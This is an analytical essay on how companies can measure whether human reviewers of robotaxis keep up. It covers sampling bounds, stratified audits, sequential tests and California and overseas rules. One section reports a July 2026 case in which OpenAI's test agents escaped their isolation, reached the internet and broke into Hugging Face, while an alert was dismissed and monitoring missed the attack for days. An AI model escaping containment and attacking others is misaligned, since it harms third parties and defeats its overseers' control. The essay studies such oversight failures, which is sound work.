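A sample with no misses doesn't show that there are none among the events that weren't sampled. Hanley and Lippman-Hand made this point in 1983, and medical researchers later recommended reporting an upper limit for complications that had not yet occurred, according to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026).

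The rule of three gives such a limit. Let p be the chance that an unflagged episode contains a miss. If the episodes are independent, the chance that n of them contain no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), so np must equal the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. Therefore

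95% upper bound on p ≈ 3/n

To show that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000, a company needs to review about 30,000 cases and find no misses. At 30 seconds each, that takes 250 hours, or a little over six working weeks for one person. *SignalCount* (2026) uses a 90% confidence bound, 2.3/n, which would reduce the work to about 190 hours but give weaker confidence in the result.

A clean sample also puts an upper bound on the share of events needing review that the system fails to flag. If the 30,000 cases come from a million unflagged episodes, the bound allows at most 100 misses. A system that flagged 2,000 events needing review in the same period would have flagged at least 95% of all such events.

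The size of the fleet doesn't appear in the formula, so 250 hours of review is enough for 1,000 cars or 100,000. But a larger fleet needs a lower miss rate to keep the number of misses the same. At an average of 12 mph, a car covers a tenth of a mile in 30 seconds, so the 4 million miles that Waymo drove each week in February 2026 contained about 40 million 30-second episodes. A miss rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 4,000 missed events a week. To show that there were fewer than 40, reviewers would have to check 3 million episodes and find no misses. That would take 25,000 hours, more than twice the total hours that Waymo's remote agents are on duty each week.

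A system that meets the target will still often fail the test. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, a sample of 30,000 contains 1.5 misses on average and has none only 22% of the time. With one miss, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so a company that planned to allow one miss would need about 47,000 cases. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies bounds of this kind to software that learns by trial and error, notes that the number of tests needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit.

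This calculation assumes that reviewers recognize every miss they see. If they recognize only a share s, the bound becomes 3/(s × n). In the visual-search experiment described earlier, volunteers overlooked 30% of targets when 1% of images contained a target. If the company's reviewers also overlooked 30% of misses, 30,000 apparently clean cases would show only that the miss rate is below about 1 in 7,000, and the company would need about 43,000 to lower that bound to 1 in 10,000. Its reviewers might do worse than the volunteers, because real misses should be much rarer than one in 100. The company can estimate s by planting known misses in the sample.

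The episodes also have to be reasonably independent. A company that took 100 episodes from each of 300 trips on one dry day would have 30,000 episodes but no information about how its system performs in rain.

### Sampling the risky cases more heavily

Stratified sampling can reduce the work by dividing episodes into groups, called strata, and sampling some more heavily than others. A company could form the groups with the same kind of risk score it uses for escalation. Suppose there are a million unflagged episodes, and misses are 100 times as common in the 5% with the highest scores as in the rest.

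| | Risky group | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 50,000 | 950,000 |
| Miss rate | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Misses | 100 | 19 |
| Best share of the reviews | 34% | 66% |
| Reviews, out of 10,600 | 3,650 | 6,950 |
| Misses that each one found represents | about 14 | about 137 |

Neyman allocation gives the best split of reviews between the groups. It samples each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its outcomes. For a miss rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.0447 in the risky group and 0.00447 in the rest. Multiplying by the group sizes gives about 2,230 and 4,250, so the risky group gets about a third of the reviews although it contains a twentieth of the episodes.

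The variance of the estimated miss rate measures how far it typically falls from the true one. With n reviews, it is

- simple random sample: 0.000119/n
- best allocation: (0.05 × 0.0447 + 0.95 × 0.00447)²/n ≈ 0.000042/n

The second figure is about 35% of the first, so 10,600 reviews give the same precision as 30,000 random ones.

Almost all of this reduction comes from sampling the risky group at a higher rate. If that group got 5% of the reviews, in line with its size, the company would need less than 1% fewer reviews than with a random sample. Splitting the reviews equally across the groups would take 39% as many as a random sample, which is nearly as good as the best allocation. The company could also do this without knowing the miss rates. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) likewise finds that equal allocation is a better default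 than proportional allocation in a rare-event problem with stock-market data.

The company then has to correct for the uneven sampling by weighting each miss by one divided by its chance of selection. Reviewers examined 7.3% of the risky group, so each miss found there represents about 14 misses in that group. If they find seven there and none elsewhere, the estimate is about 96 misses, reasonably close to the true 119. Without weights, the estimate from seven misses in 10,600 reviews would be 660 per million.

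The saving applies to the typical error of the estimate, but not to proving a low upper limit on misses. In the example, the 6,950 reviews outside the risky group would find no misses 87% of the time. Even then, by the rule of three, the miss rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,300, or 410 misses among the 950,000 episodes. A simple random sample of 30,000 would include 28,500 of these episodes, and if they were all clean, the upper limit would be 100 misses. A company that wants to prove that its supposedly safe episodes are safe therefore has to review many of them.

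If a company recalculates its allocation of reviews as results arrive, a group with no misses so far appears to have no variation, and the allocation formula assigns it no further reviews. *Adaptive multi-wave sampling for efficient chart validation* (2025) warns of this problem, and *TS-Neyman* (2026) recommends a minimum quota for every group. The quota matters because the software's confident mistakes end up in the safe group, such as a flooded street that it labels clear. If such an episode has no chance of selection, weighting the results cannot make up for its absence.

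Real risk scores may also save much less than the one in the example. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) used automatic scores to decide where to focus human effort in rating AI answers. On one set of ratings, this reduced the average squared error by only 3% for one model and 7% for another. The approach helps when the scores track where human judgments vary. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) notes that no one can choose the ideal sample, because that would require knowing which cases are defective before anyone reviews them.

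### Checking the results as they arrive

Checking results as they come in and stopping once they are good enough can invalidate the rule of three. If the true miss rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, a sample of 30,000 has a 5% chance of containing no misses. A company that drew a new sample every week and reported the first one with no misses would have a 40% chance of reporting success within ten weeks. Giving up early, by contrast, can't produce a false claim of safety. *CORE-RL* recommends adding tests only while success still looks feasible.

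*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper bound on the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure that testing has not yet revealed. The Good-Turing formula estimates this same chance. The bound remains valid however often the tester checks it.

The method works like an imaginary betting game. To test whether this chance is at least 1 in 10,000, a gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the next session will contain no new kind of failure. If the gambler bets everything at fair odds, each session without one multiplies the money by 1.0001, and after about 30,000 such sessions the gambler has 20 dollars. If the chance were 1 in 10,000 or more, the gambler would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The tester can therefore stop as soon as the money reaches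 20 dollars and claim with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1 in 10,000.

If a gambler bets everything, one new kind of failure wipes out nearly all the money. A gambler who always bets half would lose only half, but would need about 60,000 sessions without a new kind of failure to reach 20 dollars. Li and colleagues spread the money over bets of many sizes. They also hold some back for bets that start later, because the chance of a new kind of failure falls as testing uncovers the common ones.

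In tests on recorded sessions with coding agents, the method's bounds were tighter than two based on the Good-Turing formula, one of which isn't valid for repeated checking. The basic version assumes that test sessions come from the same mix of tasks as later use. An extension allows for known differences between the two, but not for the unknown ones a fleet meets in a new city.

Known kinds of failure can also be frequent even when the chance of a new kind is low. If cars drive into closed ramps every day, that failure is no longer new, and the bound on the chance of a new kind can fall while the cars keep doing it. The company still needs the rule of three or a stratified estimate for the overall miss rate.

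### Grouping and replaying events

As with the Good-Turing estimate, the result depends on how the tester groups events. One option from Li and colleagues is to count a failure as already seen if the existing fixes would deal with it. For a robotaxi company, this is more useful than grouping by appearance. Two closed ramps may look alike, but if the fix for the first relies on a digital map that doesn't show the second closure, the second is a new problem.

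Grouping can also save reviewing time. If 5,000 unflagged hard stops fall into 100 groups of similar events, reviewers could examine five at random from each group, or 500 in all. They need more than one event per group because the software may have grouped events that are similar by its measures but differ in important ways. An estimate from this sample needs weights too, since events in small groups are more likely to be selected.

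Another way to save reviewers' time is to have an automated judge read every record first. Li and colleagues show how to combine an inexpensive, imperfect judge with human checks on some sessions while keeping the guarantee. People also need to check some records that the judge didn't flag, because checking only the flagged ones would reveal its false alarms but not its misses.

Once reviewers have found a missed event, a company can run new software on the recorded sensor data to see whether it would now request help, and can change details such as the lighting or the position of the cones. The continuation audits mentioned earlier similarly start from a point in a coding agent's real session and let a model continue. Combining 100 sessions with three models and three kinds of audit gave 900 tests. The researchers compared the realism of the continuations with that of the original sessions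 and found a clear difference in only one combination of model and audit. But with ten sessions per combination, they could easily have missed smaller differences.

Replay shows whether a system handles variations of a known event, but not how often such events happen on the road. It can also become unrealistic once the new software acts differently from the old. If the recorded car drove on but the new software stops, the recording can't show how the driver behind would have reacted.

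### What companies say they audit

The audits that companies described to Markey mostly cover sessions in which a person took part. McNamara writes that Waymo's team leads use "quality assurance sampled events" in monthly coaching sessions to address gaps in agents' knowledge. In 2025 Waymo had TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audit its remote assistance program, which included a multi-day visit to one of its centers. The audit covered training, working practices and whether the agents' work was assistance rather than remote driving.

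Tesla randomly audits help-request cases, and experienced staff judge whether the operator took the correct action. An operator who lacks necessary knowledge stops live work until they have had more coaching. Interiano writes that Aurora reviews recorded sessions to improve its product and policies, and that its safety organization analyzes any crash during an active session.

A random audit of help requests can give a good estimate of how often operators answer wrongly, but not of how often cars fail to request help. None of the seven companies describes taking a random sample of unflagged driving, although some may do so for engineering purposes without mentioning it. The letters don't show whether any company has measured how often its cars fail to request help.

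### An attack traced a week after it ended

The best-documented recent case of late discovery involves software agents. In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was running cybersecurity tests in which its agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published a technical report in August with the following dates.

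| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert reveals unusual activity in a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff take a compromised internal system offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
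| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | Another alert reveals unusual activity inside OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents |

OpenAI therefore did not learn what its agents had done until nine days after the attack began, four days after the victim had made it public. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems.

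More sampling would not have prevented every mistake. The June alert reached people, who let the test continue, so that part of the failure was one of judgment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or did not act on. But OpenAI's timeline lists no alert between the restart on 7 July and 19 July, and a random sample can cover that kind of gap.

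In this case, even a small sample might have been enough. METR says that OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If there were 50,000, the 1,200 that exchanged messages made up 2.4% of them, and a random sample of 100 records would have had a 91% chance of including at least one. When only about 50 agents had joined, the chance would have been roughly 10%.

Reading 100 records would have been hard work, though, because many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes). METR had about 1,300 records and relied heavily on AI agents to analyze them, using an estimated $400,000 of computing credits over six days. The agents made mistakes that METR did not notice for some time, including one that left a large amount of data out of a draft chart.

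METR's investigation shows why searching for known signs isn't enough. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the known steps in the attack. METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI then supplied 1,196 records from a broader search. To check coverage, METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the record of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 can't establish much more than that. Even if METR had traced every message in the sample, the rule of three would give a lower bound of only 97%.

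OpenAI has since reviewed millions of past training and test runs. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is the company's own account of an attack it had already studied, so it is weak evidence of how the monitoring would handle an attack that looks different. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's detection or its planned improvements. One of those improvements addresses the mistake made in June. Staff should now pause the activity after a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

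Reviewing a sample can limit future harm, but the events in the sample have already happened. If OpenAI's staff had read a random sample every night and recognized the problem on 9 July, they could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face two days later, though the agents would already have reached the internet.

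## What evidence would show that review is feasible

To show that its reviewers can keep up, a company has to measure each of the five conditions. Before it sees the results, it also has to set the limits beyond which its claim would be wrong. Without those limits, it can present almost any result as good news. For example, it could attribute a fall in requests to better software, or a rise to more careful cars.

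### Measurements and failing results

| Condition | Measurement | Result that would count against feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging | Missed events per million miles, estimated from a random sample, with a 95% interval | The upper end of the interval is above the limit |
| Capacity | Requests per mile and per operating hour, by type and place, with the distribution of handling times | The offered load grows faster than the number of reviewers certified to handle it |
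| Timing | Median, 95th and 99th percentiles of response time, for the month and for the worst hour | Waits in the worst hour get longer as the fleet grows |
| Timing | Share of requests that pass their deadline without an answer | The share is above the limit for any type of request where lateness is dangerous |
| Correctness | Reviewers' error rates on seeded cases, separately for dangerous and safe ones | Errors on dangerous cases are above the limit, or rise when reviewers are busy |
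| Correctness | Share of right answers that the vehicle rejects | Vehicles often stay stuck after a right answer |
| Checking | Share of planted misses that examiners recognize | Examiners overlook so many that they cannot show the miss rate is below the limit |

The 95th percentile of response time is the time within which 95% of answers arrive. Even the 99th percentile for a whole month would barely change if every answer in one busy hour were late, because an hour with three times the usual number of requests contains only about 0.4% of the requests in a 30-day month. Response times in the worst hour therefore need a separate figure.

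The company also has to set a deadline for each type of request in advance and count every request still unanswered at the deadline, including those the car later withdraws. Otherwise, a request would not be counted as late if the car waited four minutes, withdrew it and turned around.

Suppose a company wants 99% of the events that need review to get a right answer in time. The system must flag the event, a reviewer must answer in time, and the answer must be right. If the company divides the allowed failures evenly among these three steps, each step can fail in only about one in 300 of the cases that reach it. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to answer about 900 seeded cases without a mistake to show that their answers are right often enough.

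The share of reviewers' correct answers that vehicles reject matters because a reviewer can do everything well and still not get the car moving. Smith speculated that Waymo's cars might have refused everything the remote staff could recommend during the San Francisco blackout. Waymo blamed a backlog of requests, and a count of rejected answers would help confirm its account.

### Why a low crash rate is not enough

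Companies can reply that most of these figures matter little. The public cares whether people get hurt, and Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers. A car that often requests help unnecessarily but hits nobody is better than one that never requests help and runs a red light. Penalizing requests would also encourage companies to make their cars request help less often, even when they should.

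This is a good argument against judging a company by its number of requests, and the table sets no limit on that number. But a low crash rate doesn't show that review works. The rate could be low even if the help is bad, because the software may rarely need help in dangerous situations. It also leaves out cars that block an ambulance without hitting anything. And it describes the fleet at its present size, but the disagreement is about what happens as the fleet grows.

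Crashes are also too rare to show quickly that reviewers' judgment is getting worse. Suppose reviewers give 20,000 answers a week, 0.5% of them are wrong, and one wrong answer in 100 leads to a crash. Suppose also that the fleet has eight crashes a week, including the one caused by a wrong answer. If the error rate doubles, the total rises to nine. Because the weekly number varies by chance, the company would need about 130 weeks of data from before the change and 130 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. If reviewers also answered 1,000 seeded cases a week, about five weeks on each side would be enough.

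A good crash record rules out the possibility that wrong answers often lead to serious collisions. If they did, a fleet that drives millions of miles a week could not keep its crash rate low for long.

### Tests that could fail

Ordinary days test reviewers only under ordinary loads, so a company has to run surge drills to test them under heavier ones. In a drill, it sends reviewers a burst of realistic requests without warning, at a quiet hour and with extra staff ready to handle the real ones. The burst should be as large as a surge from the fleet the company plans to have, which may be several times larger than its present one. The company fails the drill if too many answers miss their deadlines, or if reviewers overlook a larger share of the seeded dangers than they do on a normal day.

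In late 2024, a federal advisory committee that has since been disbanded recommended "break-the-glass plans" for transport emergencies, according to Smith. California's vehicle regulator also wants companies to describe how they test their incident response plans, and its January draft rules give simulations, dry runs and tabletop exercises as examples (California DMV, 2026). In a tabletop exercise, managers talk through an emergency, which may expose confusion about who decides what but cannot show how long the queue would get.

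A company can use simulation to find out how few reviewers it needs without putting anyone at risk. It can replay a month of recorded requests with 70 reviewers, then with fewer and fewer, until the share of late answers passes the limit. If the limit is passed at 65, the company has few reviewers to spare. The simulation will underestimate the number needed unless it includes the further requests that blocked cars cause and the slower work of tired reviewers.

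A past outage can show whether the simulation is realistic. Given the requests of 20 December 2025 and the staff then on duty, it should reproduce the delays Waymo's cars had, including when those delays began. Nobody should rely on its forecasts for a larger fleet unless it does. If it passes, Waymo could rerun the day with its new blackout marking, then with twice as many cars, then with the marking half an hour late.

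A company can test the optimists' main claim when it enters a new city, provided it first gives written forecasts to a regulator or auditor. Suppose it forecasts one request every 40 miles in the first month, with a range from 30 to 50. If the cars drive 100,000 miles and send 5,000 requests, or one every 20 miles, the forecast has failed. A forecast with a range from 10 to 200 miles would almost certainly succeed, but its success would be very weak evidence. The company should also forecast the share of events that are of a new type, the average handling time and the share of late answers. A run of accurate forecasts in cities with different streets and climates would be strong evidence that the company can plan its staffing as it expands.

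A company can test whether its reviewers could handle more vehicles by deciding at random before each shift whether each reviewer covers 43 or 60. On the 60-vehicle shifts, the spare reviewers stand by to step in if the queue grows. If late answers and errors are no more common on those shifts, the company has some evidence that it could serve more vehicles with the same staff on ordinary days. Comparing companies with different ratios of vehicles to reviewers is less reliable, because a company with easy streets or excellent software may have few late answers despite a high ratio.

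### What California's rules would reveal

In California, the Public Utilities Commission regulates passenger service, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulates the vehicles and their manufacturers.

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) introduced stoppage reports, which companies have had to file quarterly under the full definition since April 2025. For each stop of two minutes or more, companies report the time and place, what the car was blocking, whether a passenger was on board and how the stop ended. For all stops of 30 seconds or more, they report monthly totals, along with the average and median time until the car moved again.

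These figures measure how long cars stand still, not how quickly reviewers answer. The clock starts when the car stops, even if it first stopped for a red light, and a car that gets advice while moving isn't counted. Faster answers can raise the average. Suppose 900 stops last 40 seconds and 100 last three minutes, an average of 54 seconds. If reviewers cut the 900 stops to 20 seconds, those stops drop out of the report and the average rises to three minutes.

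A monthly average can also obscure one evening of long stops. If a month has about 48,400 stops of 45 seconds and a blackout adds 1,593 stops of ten minutes, the average rises only to 63 seconds and the median stays at 45. Reports on individual stops would show the long stops, but Waymo claims confidentiality for the stoppage data in its quarterly reports. The commission postponed ruling on such claims when it adopted the rules.

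The definition leaves room for judgment too. Waymo argues that, unless an expert reviews each stop, nobody can always be certain that the car needed the help it received. For the first three months of 2025, the commission avoided this problem by asking for all stops of two minutes or more, whether or not the car needed help. That count may include ordinary waiting in traffic, but a company can't shrink it by deciding that help was unnecessary. Publishing both counts would show how much the company's classification affects the total.

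The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that leave the commission's requirements unchanged, as Inside Global Tech notes, and add reports of immobilizations. An immobilization occurs when a driverless vehicle stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely. The DMV had previously learned of such incidents only from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a June hearing. Companies must now report how long the vehicle was stopped and whether several of their vehicles were stuck at the same time, which would help identify surges.

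However, the DMV does not count a car as immobilized if it waits 20 minutes for advice and then drives on. The December blackout caused 1,593 stoppage events under the commission's definition, but at most about 63 of them would have counted as immobilizations under the DMV's, because that is how many ended in manual retrieval.

The California DMV also abolished disengagement reports. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports included precautionary and routine interventions and gave little insight into safety. Companies now report when a test driver takes over in response to a system failure. The old counts were hard to interpret, but they could include cases in which the driver stepped in because the car had missed something. If the equipment was working but the software misjudged the scene, a company may decide that no failure occurred, so some evidence about missed events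 could be lost.

The new rules require remote assistants to have training and a valid driver's license, and the DMV accepts foreign licenses. Remote drivers also need individual permits. The DMV had proposed permits for assistants too but dropped the idea, partly because these workers change jobs often. The Assembly's paper describes limits on working hours only for people who remotely drive heavy trucks, and it mentions no limit on how many vehicles an assistant may serve.

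The DMV also withdrew a proposal to make companies state their response times and staff numbers for retrieving stranded vehicles, after objections that these figures change with operating needs. The figures would have been among the few direct measures of capacity in the rules. The January draft does require companies to describe their response times for remote assistance and their average and maximum network latency, but it sets no limits on them, and a company could comply by describing normal conditions.

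The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. Companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know the vehicle's situation. A log of answering times would show whether anyone had again spent 53 minutes on hold, as a city dispatcher did during the blackout. It would be little help in judging how the cars' own requests were handled, because a company could meet the limit in a surge by moving agents from the cars' queue to the phones. A quick answer also doesn't guarantee that anyone can move the car.

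Officials in California can now order autonomous vehicles out of an emergency area. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that companies have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave. An order that affects hundreds of cars at once could show how many need a person's help to find another route.

Police notices offer some outside evidence about flagging. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reports that, from July 2026, officers can issue a notice when an autonomous vehicle appears to break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond. A company could match these notices with its request log to learn how often its cars had broken the law without asking for help. The notices wouldn't cover violations that no officer saw. The Assembly's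 paper also notes that police need not send the DMV a copy, and that it's unclear how they could check whether the company had passed the notice on.

### Rules elsewhere

After robotaxis blocked first responders, Texas will require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (June 2026). A response plan can show how firefighters should reach a company, but not whether the company has enough reviewers.

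No federal law sets a standard for remote assistance in the United States. On 31 March 2026 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he would soon introduce a bill with standards for reviewers' location and qualifications, network latency and reporting. He also asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' practices. The reporting requirements would matter most for feasibility, since network latency is a small part of response time and location affects it only slightly.

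The US rules for small drones, known as Part 107, let a pilot command only one aircraft at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration grants a waiver. In August 2025 the agency proposed separate rules for routine flights beyond the operator's sight, which would let one person oversee several aircraft. A limit of one aircraft per pilot produces no evidence about how many aircraft one person can oversee. Waivers could provide that evidence if companies had to report late responses and errors at each ratio of aircraft to pilots they tried.

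Germany's law on autonomous driving, in force since July 2021, requires each vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a qualified person who can switch it off or approve a maneuver it proposes. One supervisor may be responsible for several vehicles and doesn't have to watch them constantly. The law sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor. Instead, it relies heavily on a requirement that each vehicle be able to reach a safe fallback state, called a minimal risk condition, by itself. German authorities can therefore check supervisors' qualifications more easily than they can check whether enough supervisors are available when demand is highest.

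Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, but much of it depends on further regulations, and the government aims to implement it fully in the second half of 2027. Licensed operators will have to detect and respond to problems on journeys with nobody in charge inside the vehicle. The Act also makes it a crime, in certain circumstances, for a company to give false safety information or withhold safety information. That could make the figures a regulator requests more trustworthy, although the Act doesn't specify which figures about reviewers to request.

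Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing reviewers' judgment. Developers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, understand their limits, override them and remain aware of automation bias. For some uses of biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars, which have their own EU approval rules, so it is more relevant to software agents in areas such as hiring. The article sets no maximum error rate or workload, so a company would still need seeded cases to show that its overseers catch mistakes.

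### What the TÜV SÜD audit examined

The most substantial outside check on Waymo's reviewers is the 2025 TÜV SÜD audit, which covered training and working practices. McNamara describes the audit without mentioning a surge drill, measurements of response times at peak hours or an error rate on planted test cases.

The audit is useful evidence that Waymo had a properly organized program, but very weak evidence about its capacity, which fell short in the blackout that December. A future audit could provide much of the missing evidence on capacity without new fieldwork if the auditors had access to the request logs. They could then calculate the share of late answers and simulate the effect of a larger fleet.

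### How much companies should disclose

The companies have a reasonable argument for keeping some figures secret. A competitor who knew how often Waymo's cars asked for help with each type of event in each city could see where its software was weak and how quickly it was improving. This concern is much less convincing for figures on late answers, because anyone standing at a junction can see how long a car blocks it.

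A common definition, like the commission's for stoppage events, would make different companies' figures comparable. Without one, a company's figures are still comparable from month to month if it keeps its definition fixed. A company that changed its definition could publish figures under both the old and new definitions for a few months.

Waymo and an industry association also warned the commission that data on routine stops could mislead the public. The commission's staff had proposed reports of every minimal risk condition. Waymo, Cruise and Zoox wanted to report only the stops that ended with someone retrieving the car, while San Francisco argued that even a record of every call for remote assistance could be helpful. The commission chose reports of stops that lasted longer than a minimum time. It called the worry about misleading the public premature, because it could decide later how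 much of the data to publish and in what form.

Smith argues more broadly that Waymo should explain what went wrong in each serious incident, what it doesn't yet know, and when it has made each correction. He also points out that emergency services in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidizing the development of these vehicles. A city that sends firefighters to move stranded cars has a good claim to know how often they are likely to be needed again.

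Companies could publish some of the evidence and share the rest confidentially. The DMV can already have outside experts review a company's safety evidence under confidentiality agreements. These experts could examine request rates by type and place, while the company published the share of late answers, its worst hour, reviewers' errors on seeded cases and the estimated number of missed events. Confidential review alone would be a poor substitute for publication, because outsiders could not check the experts' conclusions or compare progress over time.

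Waymo's conduct suggests that publishing this kind of figure does little harm. The company first called its total of blackout stoppages confidential, then released it. The public learned how badly the surge had affected the fleet, and it's hard to see what the total could have taught a competitor about the software.
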